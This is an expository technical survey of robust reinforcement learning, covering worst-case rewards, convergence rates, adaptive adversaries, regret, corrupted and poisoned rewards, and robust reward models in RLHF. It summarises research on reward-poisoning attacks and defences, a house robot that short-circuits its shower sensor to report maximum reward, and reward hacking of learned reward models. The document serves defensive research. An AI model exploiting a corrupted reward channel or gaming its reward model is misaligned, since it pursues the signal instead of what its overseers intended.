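For p = 1, the penalty is α times the largest occupancy, and the robust return has a kink wherever two state-action pairs tie for the largest occupancy. With radius 0.5 in the two-route example, the slope in x is 5.4 just below x = 0.5 and −3.6 just above it. Gadot and colleagues leave this case to future work and expect the convergence rate may be worse.

A local maximum at a kink in the worst-case return is also a global maximum. At a kink, several rewards in the uncertainty set give the policy the same worst-case return. If no direction improves that return to first order, then by the minimax theorem some weighted average of these rewards has a gradient with no first-order improvement toward any other policy. This average is also a worst-case reward, so the proof of gradient dominance applies to it and shows that the policy is optimal. However, steps of fixed size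 can still jump back and forth across the maximum.

One remedy is to replace the L1 ball with an L_p ball with p slightly above 1, so that q is large but finite. With N state-action pairs, the L_q norm is at least the largest occupancy and at most N^(1/q) times that occupancy. For N = 100 and q = 100, the penalty is at most 4.7 per cent too high. The error shrinks like 1/q while the curvature grows in proportion to q, so reaching an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² updates.

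| Ball | Smooth in the action probabilities? | Order of updates for accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | No, it has kinks | 1/ε² with a smoothed penalty |
| 1 < p ≤ 2 | Yes | 1/ε |
| 2 < p < ∞ | Not where a probability goes to zero | 1/ε^(3−q) with a floor |
| p = ∞ | Yes, the penalty is constant | 1/ε |

### How the rates compare

Gadot and colleagues set their rate beside those for other robust problems. All of the following count updates with exact gradients:

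| Uncertainty | Source of the rate | Order of updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | Xiao (2022) | 1/ε |
| L_p ball of rewards, 1 < p ≤ 2 | Gadot and colleagues | 1/ε |
| Rectangular L_p sets of rewards | Gadot and colleagues, using Kumar, Usmanova and colleagues (2023) | 1/ε |
| R-contamination of transitions | Wang and Zou (2022) | 1/ε³ |
| General sets of transition kernels | Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023) | 1/ε⁴ |

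The rate for s-rectangular reward sets has the same exception as the rate for balls, because the penalty in each state, α_s‖π_s‖_q, also has unbounded curvature when p is above 2. The exception doesn't arise for (s,a)-rectangular sets, because the robust problem is then an ordinary one with lower rewards.

In the R-contamination model, the next state usually follows the nominal kernel, but with a small fixed probability an adversary chooses it. The worst-case state can change abruptly as the policy changes. These changes create kinks in the robust value function, which Wang and Zou smooth to obtain their convergence rate.

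The result for general kernels assumes that a nearly worst-case kernel is available at every update. Kumar and colleagues stress that finding this kernel is the hard part. In 2025 they still gave 1/ε⁴ as the rate for non-rectangular sets. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, 1/ε is 100, 1/ε³ is 1 million and 1/ε⁴ is 100 million. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that uncertain kernels need more updates.

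The constants also differ. Gadot and colleagues list a factor of SA for the non-robust problem and, once q replaces p, (SA)^2.5 A for the L2 ball. With ten states and five actions, the second factor is about 1,800 times the first. Most of this difference comes from the loose value of β. The tighter bound reduces the ratio to about seven when the radius is comparable to the rewards.

### Robust general-utility reinforcement learning

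*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* extends the worst-case problem to objectives that aren't linear in the occupancy measure. Liu and colleagues write it as

min over θ of max over ξ of f_ξ(λ_θ),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, λ_θ is its occupancy measure normalised to sum to 1, and f_ξ is a cost whose parameters ξ the adversary chooses from a convex, compact set. Setting ξ = R and f_ξ(λ) = −⟨R, λ⟩ gives the reward-robust problem. Reinforcement learning with safety constraints is another special case, in which the adversary chooses the price of violating each constraint.

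In the first of their two regimes, f is convex in λ and strongly concave in ξ, which means that it curves downwards at least at some rate ν > 0 in every direction of ξ. The worst-case cost Γ(θ) is then smooth, with a constant that contains the term 1/ν. After K agent updates of size η in their alternating algorithm, the average squared length of the projected gradient of Γ is at most

8(Γ(θ_0) − Γ*)/(ηK) + sampling error + error in the adversary's choice.

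Liu and colleagues choose a step size η of order 1/√K and report a rate of 1/√K. Their theorem also allows a fixed step size, which would shrink the first term at the faster rate of 1/K.

The proof shows only that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where the gradient predicts no local improvement. But every f_ξ is convex in λ, so hidden concavity applies with the sign reversed. Therefore, if the agent stores a table of action probabilities and M is finite, every stationary point is a global optimum. This doesn't follow when the policy is a neural network, because changing the network to improve the policy in one state may make it worse in another.

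Linear rewards lack this strong concavity, but penalizing the adversary by (ν/2)‖R − R0‖² for changing the reward provides it. This penalty is needed when the uncertainty set is a polytope, but not when it is an L2 ball. If every reward in the set lies within an L2 distance α of R0, the penalty raises the robust return per step by at most να²/2. An accuracy of ε then requires ν of order ε, and in the tabular case the number of updates is of order 1/ε².

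Liu and colleagues also prove a result that covers linear rewards directly, for tabular problems with a known transition kernel. The agent and the adversary each take one small gradient step per round, and the agent updates its occupancy measure instead of its policy. After K rounds, the averaged occupancy measure is within order 1/√K of the global optimum. The proof requires only concavity in ξ, so the result holds for L1 balls and polytopes, and it doesn't involve the mismatch coefficient. Averaging failed for best responses but works here because both sides take small steps. However, each round requires solving a quadratic programme to project onto the polytope of occupancy measures.

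The second regime does not assume concavity in ξ. In Liu and colleagues' example, the agent explores by maximising the smallest singular value of a matrix of visited features, and the adversary distorts the features. The adversary's problem can then have several separate local optima, and simple gradient steps may cycle. The algorithm for this regime adds a penalty (σ/2)‖θ − θ_k‖² for moving the policy away from its current parameters θ_k, and a similar penalty for the adversary. If σ is large enough, the penalised problem has exactly one solution. The algorithm approaches it with extragradient steps, in which each side computes a trial step and then updates from its original point using the gradient at the trial point. The solution becomes the centre for the next penalties, and the squared length of the combined gradient falls at the rate log K/K.

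This rate also assumes the Minty condition, which requires a solution that the combined gradient step never points away from, whatever the current policy and adversary. Liu and colleagues call the condition standard, but ordinary reinforcement learning can violate it. In the version of the two-routes example with a useless action in A, known rewards and 5 per cent of runs starting in A, the only possible solution is x = y = 1. At x = 0.1 and y = 0, the gradient points away from this solution because A looks bad until the agent has learned what to do there. Gradient dominance still holds in this example, so the Minty condition excludes problems that policy gradient can solve.

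In experiments for the first regime, the objective fell and then stabilised during fine-tuning of a 70-million-parameter language model under a safety constraint. However, this objective is linear in the adversary's variable, so it lacks the strong concavity that the theorem requires. In the second regime, the loss and both gradients decreased and levelled off on a small synthetic problem. The experiments test whether training stabilises, but not how well the trained policies perform when the utility changes.

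### Sampled gradients and neural networks

Gadot and colleagues' theorem assumes exact gradients, which require a known transition kernel. For agents that learn from runs, Liu and colleagues show that the estimated occupancy measure has an expected squared L2 error of at most 1/m + γ^(2H), given m runs of length H. At γ = 0.9, a hundred runs of 44 steps give a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.1, regardless of the number of states.

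Occupancies estimated from m runs can still be too imprecise for computing a worst-case reward. On an L2 ball, the formula for the cuts to the reward divides by the norm of the occupancies. If the agent visits N state-action pairs equally often, this norm is 1/√N, so the relative error in the cuts can be as large as √(N/m). Guaranteeing the cuts to within 10 per cent can therefore take 100N runs for every update. If each run visits many different pairs, the error is below this bound, and fewer runs are enough.

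In the first regime, the sampling error shrinks only with more runs per update, not with more updates. In the second regime, Liu and colleagues increase the number of runs per gradient like k² and the number of inner steps like log k, where k is the outer round. The log K/K rate is therefore measured in outer rounds, not runs. K rounds use about K³ log K runs, so reducing the squared gradient to ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ runs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

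The assumptions also limit how fast log π(a|s) can change with the parameters. This rules out updating the action probabilities directly unless they have a positive lower bound, because the slope of the logarithm grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. A softmax policy satisfies the condition, but the assumptions also require the parameters to stay in a bounded set, which implicitly gives every action's probability a positive lower bound.

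Gadot and colleagues only sketch a convergence argument for their actor-critic algorithm. If the policy changes much more slowly than the estimates of the Q-values and visit frequencies, every policy update uses nearly correct values, and they conclude that the policy converges to the robust optimum. The argument gives no convergence rate, and it assumes that the estimates converge to the right quantities, which the visit-frequency estimates don't do under the printed update. Even with a corrected update, the argument doesn't establish convergence to the robust optimum when neural networks replace the tables, as they did in Mountain Car and Ant.

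## Rewards that change over time or are attacked

The penalty α‖d‖_q is the largest loss an adversary can cause by picking one reward function from an L_p ball and keeping it for the whole run. The policy gradient method and its convergence guarantees also assume one fixed reward function from this ball. But a shop's profit per sale changes with demand, and an attacker may react to what the agent does. An adversary that changes the reward function during the run can cause larger losses, even when limited to the same ball.

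### Four adversaries

A fixed adversary knows the policy and chooses one reward function before the run starts. A scheduled adversary also chooses in advance, but picks a separate reward function for each time step. A state-aware adversary picks the reward function for each step after seeing the agent's current state. A training-time adversary changes the rewards the agent learns from, but not the true reward.

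Let p_t be the list of probabilities of the state-action pairs at step t, so d = Σ_t γ^t p_t. The table below covers the adversaries that change the true reward. Its third column is for γ = 0.9, an L2 ball, and an agent that alternates between two states with one action each.

| Adversary | Largest loss on an L_p ball | Alternating agent | Best guarantee on the two routes, disc of radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
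| Fixed | α‖d‖_q | 7.1α | 5.4 |
| Scheduled | α Σ_t γ^t ‖p_t‖_q | 10α | 5.4 |
| State-aware | α Σ_s d(s)‖π_s‖_q | 10α | 4.5 |

The coupled-set formula is exact only for the fixed adversary. It also covers a training-time adversary whose changes to the rewards are the same at every visit and have a norm of at most a known α. The agent then treats the altered rewards as R0, and the true reward lies in the ball around them. If the attacker adjusts its changes as the agent learns, there may be no single R0 on which to center the ball.

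### Changing the reward on a schedule

At step t, a scheduled adversary can lower the expected reward by at most α‖p_t‖_q, and this loss has weight γ^t in the return. By the triangle inequality, the largest total loss this adversary can cause is at least α‖d‖_q, the loss from the best fixed choice.

The alternating agent makes 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … = 5.26 discounted visits to the state where it starts and 4.74 to the other. A fixed adversary has to divide its budget between the two states, which reduces the agent's return by √(5.26² + 4.74²) α ≈ 7.1α. A scheduled adversary knows where the agent will be and applies the whole budget there at every step, which reduces the return by 10α.

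The two losses are equal if p_t is the same at every step. In the two-route example, the agent is in A with probability x at every step after the first, so the adversary gains nothing from a schedule. It gains almost nothing against any agent whose state distribution settles in far fewer than 1/(1−γ) steps. Many real errors have a constant part and a changing part. If the alternating agent faces a constant error of norm up to 0.4 and a changing one of norm up to 0.1, it loses at most 0.4 × 7.08 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.83. This is closer to the 3.54 for a constant error of 0.5 than to the 5 for a changing error of the same size.

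When the adversary changes the rewards on a schedule, the best policy may depend on the time. Suppose the alternating agent, which moves from its first state to the second and straight back, may also stay in the first state, and both states have the same nominal reward. If the agent tosses a coin at step 0 to decide whether to stay for one step, and alternates from then on, it is equally likely to be in either state at every later step, and its largest loss is 7.36α. No stationary policy has a largest loss below about 7.59α. The earlier proof that stationary policies are enough does not apply here, because it matched only the discounted totals in d, and a scheduled adversary's choices depend on each p_t separately.

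### An adversary that sees the state

When the agent is in state s, only the row of rewards for s matters. A state-aware adversary can choose the member of U with the worst row for s, then choose again at the next state. Because it doesn't have to use the same reward function in every state, the constraints that link rewards across states no longer restrict it. The agent therefore faces the rectangular hull of U, even though each reward function the adversary uses lies in U.

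In the two-route example, the adversary sees which route the agent took and cuts that route's reward by 0.5 per step. Every policy loses 4.5, so the agent should always go to A, and its best guarantee falls from 5.4 to 4.5. The robust Bellman recursion is too pessimistic when the reward is fixed and comes from a coupled set, but it is exact against this adversary. A designer who expects an opponent to watch the agent should therefore use a rectangular set.

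Gadot and colleagues remark that a robust agent can deal with arbitrary time-varying rewards within the uncertainty set, but this is not true in general for coupled balls. Their objective minimises over a single reward function for all time steps, and the alternating agent can lose about 40 per cent more than their formula allows. The remark is true for s-rectangular sets, where the worst row in each state is the same at every step and an adversary gains nothing by waiting. It is also true if the rewards fluctuate randomly around a constant mean in U, independently of what the agent does, because only the mean affects the expected return.

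Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) also mention time-varying rewards in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, but they use (s,a)-rectangular sets. Their planner searches a tree of possible futures and gives each state-action pair its own lowest expected reward. The resulting values remain valid even if the adversary sees both the state and the action.

### Regret when the reward changes between runs

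So far the agent has had to commit to a policy without seeing the rewards. If it makes many runs and sees the reward function after each one, it can adapt. Online learning theory studies this case without any uncertainty set: in run k an adversary may choose any bounded reward function R_k. *Online learning in MDPs with linear function approximation and bandit feedback* (2020) gives the standard measure of success, which is the regret against the best stationary policy in hindsight:

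Reg(K) = max over π of Σ_k ⟨R_k, d_π⟩ − Σ_k ⟨R_k, d_k⟩,

where d_k is the occupancy measure of the agent's policy in run k. If the regret grows more slowly than K, the agent does as well per run, in the long term, as if it had known the average reward from the beginning.

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) studied a single endless run in which the reward changes at every step and the transition kernel is known. Their agent runs a separate learning algorithm in each state, which raises the probability of each action according to its Q-value under the latest reward and the current policy. This works because, by the performance difference lemma, the total regret is a weighted sum of the regrets in the individual states. Their regret bound is of order τ²√(T log A) after T steps with A actions, where τ measures how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. The number of states doesn't appear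 in the bound.

Zimin and Neu (2013) instead update the occupancy measure as a whole. They assume runs of L steps, a known kernel and rewards between 0 and 1. After run k, the agent solves

d_(k+1) = argmax over d of [η⟨R_k, d⟩ − D(d‖d_k)],

where d ranges over the polytope of valid occupancy measures, η is a step size and D is the relative entropy, a KL divergence for lists that need not sum to 1. The solution takes two steps. The agent multiplies each occupancy d_k(s, a) by e^(ηR_k(s,a)), which generally breaks the flow equations, and then moves to the valid occupancy measure closest in relative entropy.

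With N state-action pairs, the distance from the starting point contributes at most L log(N/L)/η to the regret, and the steps themselves contribute at most ηLK. The best step size gives

Reg(K) ≤ 2L√(K log(N/L)).

If the agent sees only the rewards it collects, it divides each one by the probability of visiting that state-action pair, which makes the estimate right on average. The bound then rises to 2√(LNK log(N/L)). With L = 10 steps, N = 100 pairs and K = 10,000 runs, the bound is 0.96 per run out of a possible 10, compared with 0.30 when the agent sees all the rewards.

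On the two routes, the update multiplies the odds of going to A by e^(η(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the latest rewards per step. This is the multiplicative weights rule for choosing between two experts.

Later work does not require a known kernel. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (2019) keeps a set of plausible kernels and searches over the occupancy measures that any of them allows. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (2019) extends this to agents that see only the rewards they collect. Both obtain regret of order LS√(AK) for S states, up to logarithmic factors.

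These methods solve a problem over the whole polytope after every run. Policy optimisation needs only Q-values and a separate update in each state, as in Even-Dar and colleagues' method, but it explores less reliably. Shani, Efroni and colleagues (2020) proved a regret bound of order K^(2/3) for policy optimisation with an unknown kernel and partial feedback. Luo, Wei and Lee (2021) reduced the bound to order √K by adding a bonus for actions that lead to rarely visited states. Sherman, Cohen and colleagues (2023) also reached √K for processes with linear structure when the agent sees the whole reward function after each run.

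Low regret is still possible in principle if the adversary also changes the transitions. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) gives a regret bound of order τ²√(T S A log(AT)). But the algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in a comparison set, and the number of policies needed to approximate all policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

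### Low regret and a worst-case guarantee

A low-regret agent achieves the robust guarantee on average without knowing the uncertainty set. Suppose every R_k lies in the disc of radius 0.5. The best policy in hindsight maximizes return under the average of the R_k, which also lies in the disc because the disc is convex. By the earlier minimax argument, some route earns at least 5.4 under any reward function in the disc. The agent's average return is therefore at least 5.4 − Reg(K)/K. With the multiplicative update and a well-chosen step size, this is at least 5.36 after 10,000 runs.

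By the same argument, these algorithms can also train a robust policy, with a guarantee like the one for Liu and colleagues' averaged gradient steps. After each update, a simulated adversary picks the worst member of U, and the agent responds with Zimin and Neu's rule. The average of the agent's occupancy measures then has a robust return within Reg(K)/K of the optimum.

Low regret doesn't replace the robust guarantee when the agent can't observe the true reward. A policy trained once and deployed without feedback has no later runs to make up for poor results. Even with feedback, an agent may do badly in its first runs, because the bound applies only to total regret. Regret also compares policies on the rewards that occurred, so it ignores how an opponent might have reacted to a different policy.

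A good worst-case guarantee doesn't imply low regret either. If the nominal reward is right in every run, the robust policy with x = 4/7 earns 8.61, while always going to A earns 9. The robust policy's regret then grows by 0.39 with every run.

### Noisy and corrupted rewards

In many applications, the feedback the agent gets is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this with a true reward for each state and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes. The function may depend on the state. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reports the maximum reward.

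They prove that without any limit on the corruption, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Any true reward function with values between 0 and 1 can be reversed by replacing each reward r with 1 − r. A suitable corruption function makes the original and reversed versions produce the same observations, so no behaviour can do well in both. In the example with two routes, always going to A or always going to B can give a regret of up to 9, while choosing by coin toss gives at most 4.5 on average, so the lower bound of one half can be reached.

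To get further, Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt, a cap like the one Mannor and colleagues use. Everitt and colleagues reject a small limit on each error because their examples violate it. In the shower example, the observed reward is the maximum when the true reward is near zero. The same objection applies to any L_p ball with a small radius.

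The cap alone doesn't protect an agent that commits to the most promising state. Even in an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state and many states have high rewards, the regret per step can approach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. This holds even for a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, because its observations can't rule out that the state it settled on has the lowest true reward.

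Randomising helps, for the same reason that a robust agent mixes routes. Suppose there are 100 risky states, at most two are corrupt, and at least ten have a true reward of 0.9 or more. An agent that picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least 0.9 finds a good one with probability at least 10/12. If it stays in the state it picks, it earns at least 0.75 per step on average, while the agents in the theorem can end up with 0.01. Everitt and colleagues call this approach quantilisation. It depends on good states being much more common than corrupt ones.

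A better remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. In the usual setting, the agent can observe the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, so it has no other observation to check the faulty sensor against. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can recover the true reward if it can observe each state from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, a majority vote is always right. This works for broken sensors, which affect only what the agent perceives in a particular place. It doesn't help when a supervisor is mistaken about the shower, because the supervisor will give the same wrong answer wherever the agent asks.

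*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) proves a stronger result under a stronger assumption. It assumes that rewards take finitely many values and that a confusion matrix C, the same in every state, gives the probability that the agent observes value j when the true value is i. If C is invertible, the agent can replace each observed value with the corresponding entry of C⁻¹r, where r lists the possible values. For any true reward, the expected value of the replacement equals that reward.

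Suppose a sensor on the two routes reports A's reward of 1 as 0 one time in five, but always reports B's reward of 0.9 correctly. A's observed average is then 0.8, so an ordinary agent chooses B. The surrogate for an observed 1 is 1.25, which restores A's average to 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The agent then chooses A again and sacrifices no reward for robustness, because the noise distribution is known exactly.

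Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogates converges to the optimal policy, with an upper bound on the number of samples that grows by a factor of 1/det(C)². This factor is 25 for a reward with two values that the sensor flips 40 per cent of the time. They also estimate C during training by treating the majority of repeated observations as the truth. This method requires deterministic true rewards and can't detect a reward that is wrong in the same way at every visit. In their experiments, surrogates raised PPO's average score on five Atari games by 84.6 per cent at an error rate of 10 per cent, and by 80.8 per cent at an error rate of 30 per cent.

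In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024) drop the requirement that the agent know the number of reward levels. A neural network divides the reward range into intervals and predicts how often each interval occurs for a given transition. The agent then shifts each observed reward to the most likely interval. The method matched or beat every competing method in 44 of 48 settings, while the best earlier method did so in 11. It still requires the correct interval to be the most common one, so an error that occurs most of the time would also defeat it.

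### Defences against poisoned rewards

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) considers attackers who want the agent to adopt a particular policy and can change each reward by a limited amount. It proves that no attack can succeed if this limit is below a certain threshold, and that attacks are feasible if it is above a second, higher threshold. In the two-route example, an agent that knows the average reported rewards still chooses A if each of the two uncertain rewards changes by less than 0.05. The paper also shows that attackers who respond to the agent's learning can succeed in polynomially many steps in the number of states, when those who don't respond need exponentially many. Testing a defence only against constant changes may therefore make it look safer than it is.

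Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, derive an uncertainty set from the attacker's motives. They assume that the attacker makes the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that gives its target policy a lead of ε over every other deterministic policy. The agent sees only the poisoned reward, but the target is easy to identify because it is the best policy under that reward. An attacker who minimises its effort stops as soon as the lead is ε, so any alternative with a lead to overcome of exactly ε may have been better before the attack. The true reward must equal the poisoned one plus non-negative multiples of

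d_alternative − d_target,

with one such term for each alternative that differs from the target in a single action and trails by exactly ε.

Suppose the poisoned rewards on the two routes are 1 and 0.9, and the agent knows that the attacker aims for a lead of 0.9 in the return. The true rewards are then (1 − k, 0.9 + k) for some unknown k ≥ 0. This set is coupled and unbounded. An agent that always goes to A earns 9(1 − k), which can be arbitrarily low. An even split earns 8.55 for every k, and no other policy guarantees more. The disc of radius 0.5 around the poisoned rewards allows a guarantee of only 5.4, because it includes many reward functions that no efficient attacker would have turned into (1, 0.9).

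In general, a linear programme finds the best defence policy, and that policy's return under the true reward is at least its return under the poisoned one. In an earlier version of the paper, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) also bound the policy's regret. When actions have almost no effect on transitions, this regret can be roughly half that of the attacker's target policy. In the two-route example, it is exactly half whenever B is truly the better route. In a chain of four states, the defence policy scored 0.03 under the true reward, compared with −0.42 for the attacker's target and 0.34 for the true optimum.

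What the agent knows about the attacker's costs matters a great deal:

| How the attacker measures its changes | Is there a guarantee? | Can the agent compute the best defence efficiently? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 norm, known to the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Some L_p norm with finite p, unknown | Yes | No, NP-hard |
| L∞ norm, known | Not always | No, NP-hard |
| Any cost function at all | No | – |

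The L∞ norm is a problem because it depends only on the largest change, so the attacker can alter many other rewards by up to that amount without increasing the norm, hiding their original values. If p is unknown but finite, the agent can still defend itself simply by never taking the action the target policy would take. This policy earns at least as much under the true reward as under the poisoned one. In the two-route example, it always goes to B and earns at least 8.1.

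The defence also depends on an upper limit for ε. If the agent sets the limit below 0.9 in the two-route example, it treats the rewards as untampered and goes to A, as the attacker wanted. If it sets the limit at 0.9 or above and there was no attack, it splits its visits unnecessarily and loses 0.45. Noise added after the attack also prevents the agent from identifying which alternatives trail by exactly ε. Banihashem and colleagues found that a looser test for ties helps with noise but can lower the return when there is none.

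In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) let the agent learn this limit over T rounds, each with a new reward function. The attacker chooses ε in each round and adapts to the agent's past choices. The agent picks one of D values for the limit, applies the defence and sees how well its policy did under the true reward. If it picks values using Exp3, a standard algorithm for choosing among options when only the chosen option's result is visible, its regret against the best single value is at most of order √(TD log D). Even an agent that sees the true reward function and the attacker's strategy after each round can't improve on order √T if the environment chooses the rewards adversarially. If the true rewards are drawn at random from one distribution, such an agent can reduce its regret to an order between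 log T and T^(1/3), depending on how the attacker learns.

In a nine-state navigation task, the agent had to compare only 20 values of the limit, while an agent that ignored the poisoned rewards had to compare all 512 deterministic policies and learned much more slowly. However, the agent's performance is measured against the best fixed limit, not the true optimum. The method also needs a score after every round that the attacker has not altered. If the attacker could alter the scores as well as the rewards, the no-free-lunch theorem would apply again.

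## Learned reward models in language-model training

Developers of language models usually fit the reward to human judgements. The fitted reward serves as the nominal reward R0, and it can be wrong even without an attacker.

### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see a prompt s with two responses and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that they prefer response a to response b with probability

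1/(1 + e^(−[R(s, a) − R(s, b)])).

A response whose reward is 1.1 higher therefore wins about 75 per cent of comparisons. The reward model is a pretrained language model with a new last layer that outputs a single score,

R(s, a) = φᵀe(s, a),

where e(s, a) is a long list of features, called the embedding, and φ contains one weight per feature. Developers choose the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely. They then train the language model, usually with PPO, to maximise

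E[R0(s, a)] − τ KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the language model before this stage.

The labels limit the quality of R0. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, found that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70 per cent of the time, and AI annotators about 64 per cent. The resulting reward errors are correlated across prompts because the same weights score every response. If the comparisons happen to favour long summaries, the weight on length will be too high, and long responses will get inflated scores even on topics no annotator has seen.

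### Coupling without state frequencies

If a whole response counts as one action, the prompt is the only state and each run lasts one step. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) starts from this model, known as a contextual bandit. The occupancy of a prompt-response pair (s, a) is the frequency of the prompt times π(a | s). Since users choose the prompts, state entropy is the same for every policy, and a bonus for it has no effect. In a long conversation, a response influences the next prompt, so state entropy can depend on the policy.

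Coupling still matters, because prompts share the reward model's parameters. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the developer could replace the current answer to each with a new one. Two reward models fit the data equally well but disagree about the gains:

| Scores used | Gain on prompt 1 | Gain on prompt 2 | Average gain from both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
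| Second model | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Lower score for each response | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

A policy trained on the lower of the two reward models' scores for each response keeps both old answers, even though changing both would gain 0.2 on average whichever model is right. The last row is the worst corner of the rectangular hull and matches neither model.

The table lists gains over the current answer because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged. If two reward models have different constants, the minimum of their rewards is meaningless. They therefore push the two rewards in each training pair towards a sum of zero. Subtracting the reward of a baseline response also removes the constant. The baseline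 policy then has a robust return of zero, so the best robust policy is at least as good as the baseline under every reward in the set.

The main constructions differ in their sets and costs:

| Uncertainty set | What the developer optimises | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several separate reward models | The lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement | Training, storing and querying every model |
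| Several output heads on one shared model | A mixture of the nominal and the lowest score | Little more than one reward model |
| An ellipsoid around the d last-layer weights | The worst average reward over the ellipsoid | One d × d matrix and about d² operations per response |
| All reward models, with a price for fitting the data badly | A preference loss plus an imitation loss | One extra loss term, no separate reward model |

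### Ensembles and the lowest score

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tested three ways to combine the scores for each response: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators so that the true reward would be known. This model labelled responses to 46,000 prompts, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

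The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt and reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single model by about 30 per cent without label noise and about 75 per cent with it. The gold score never fell as n grew when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or penalizing variance, but it did fall with noisy labels when the scores were averaged. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline in gold score, but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

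Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. An adversary may change the probabilities of the possible scores for a response, but pays ρ times the KL divergence from the original probabilities. The worst-case score is then

−ρ log E[e^(−R/ρ)].

The exact formula approaches the mean score as ρ grows and the minimum as ρ goes to zero. For Gaussian scores, it equals mean − variance/(2ρ). This variance rule can be badly wrong for other distributions. If eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it 0, then at ρ = 0.05 the exact formula gives 0.08, but the variance rule gives −0.8, which is lower than any model's score.

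Hahami and colleagues suggest setting ρ equal to the KL weight τ, which removes a parameter to tune. They chose this for simplicity and report no experiments, so it is only a starting point. Their adversary also treats each response separately, so the formula loses the same gains from coupling as the minimum in the two-prompt example.

Yan and colleagues' objective does take the minimum over whole reward models. They maximise

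λ · (nominal return) + (1 − λ) · (lowest return under any model in the set),

with the usual KL penalty in both terms. This is again a max-min problem, over a smaller set, because mixing the two returns is the same as moving every reward model a fraction λ of the way towards the nominal one. The weight λ thus does the job of a radius. However, their account of the experiments describes taking the lowest score for individual responses, which would replace the coupled set with its rectangular hull.

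Their reward model has five heads on a shared base model, and each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the nominal reward. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with PPO at six values of λ. Average benchmark accuracy was above that of standard RLHF by 0.99 per cent at λ = 0.4 and 1.40 per cent at λ = 0.6 after 200 steps, and by 2.42 and 2.03 per cent after 800 steps. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so the gains mainly show that robust training did less damage to existing abilities, and are weaker evidence that people preferred the answers.

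Yan and colleagues attribute part of the minimum's benefit to its narrower range. In a 200-step test with purely random scores from each head, the minimum did less harm than unmodified random scores, and a constant reward did the least harm. But averaging narrows the range more. The mean of five independent standard normal scores has a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.67 for their minimum. If a narrow range were the main reason for the benefit, the mean would work better than the minimum. In their comparison, the mean performed between the minimum and the maximum, and it tended to lead to a decline late in training. A better explanation is that the minimum discourages responses on which the heads disagree.

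Putting all the reward heads on one encoder saves memory but makes the ensemble less varied. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one linear head per reward function on a shared encoder and takes the minimum of their outputs. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, small trainable additions inside the network, prevented reward hacking better than linear heads. This fits the idea that heads using the same features inherit the same errors.

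### Ellipsoids from preference data

Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are known and fixed, so only the weights φ are uncertain. For each of n comparisons, let Δ be the difference between the embeddings of the two responses, and let Σ be the average of ΔΔᵀ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood estimate φ̂:

√((φ − φ̂)ᵀ Σ (φ − φ̂)) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

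A pessimistic policy maximises the worst-case reward over this set. If the comparisons cover the relevant responses, it falls short of the best policy by an amount of the same order. A policy that maximises the reward estimated from φ̂ has no such guarantee, since Zhu and colleagues prove that in some problems its expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

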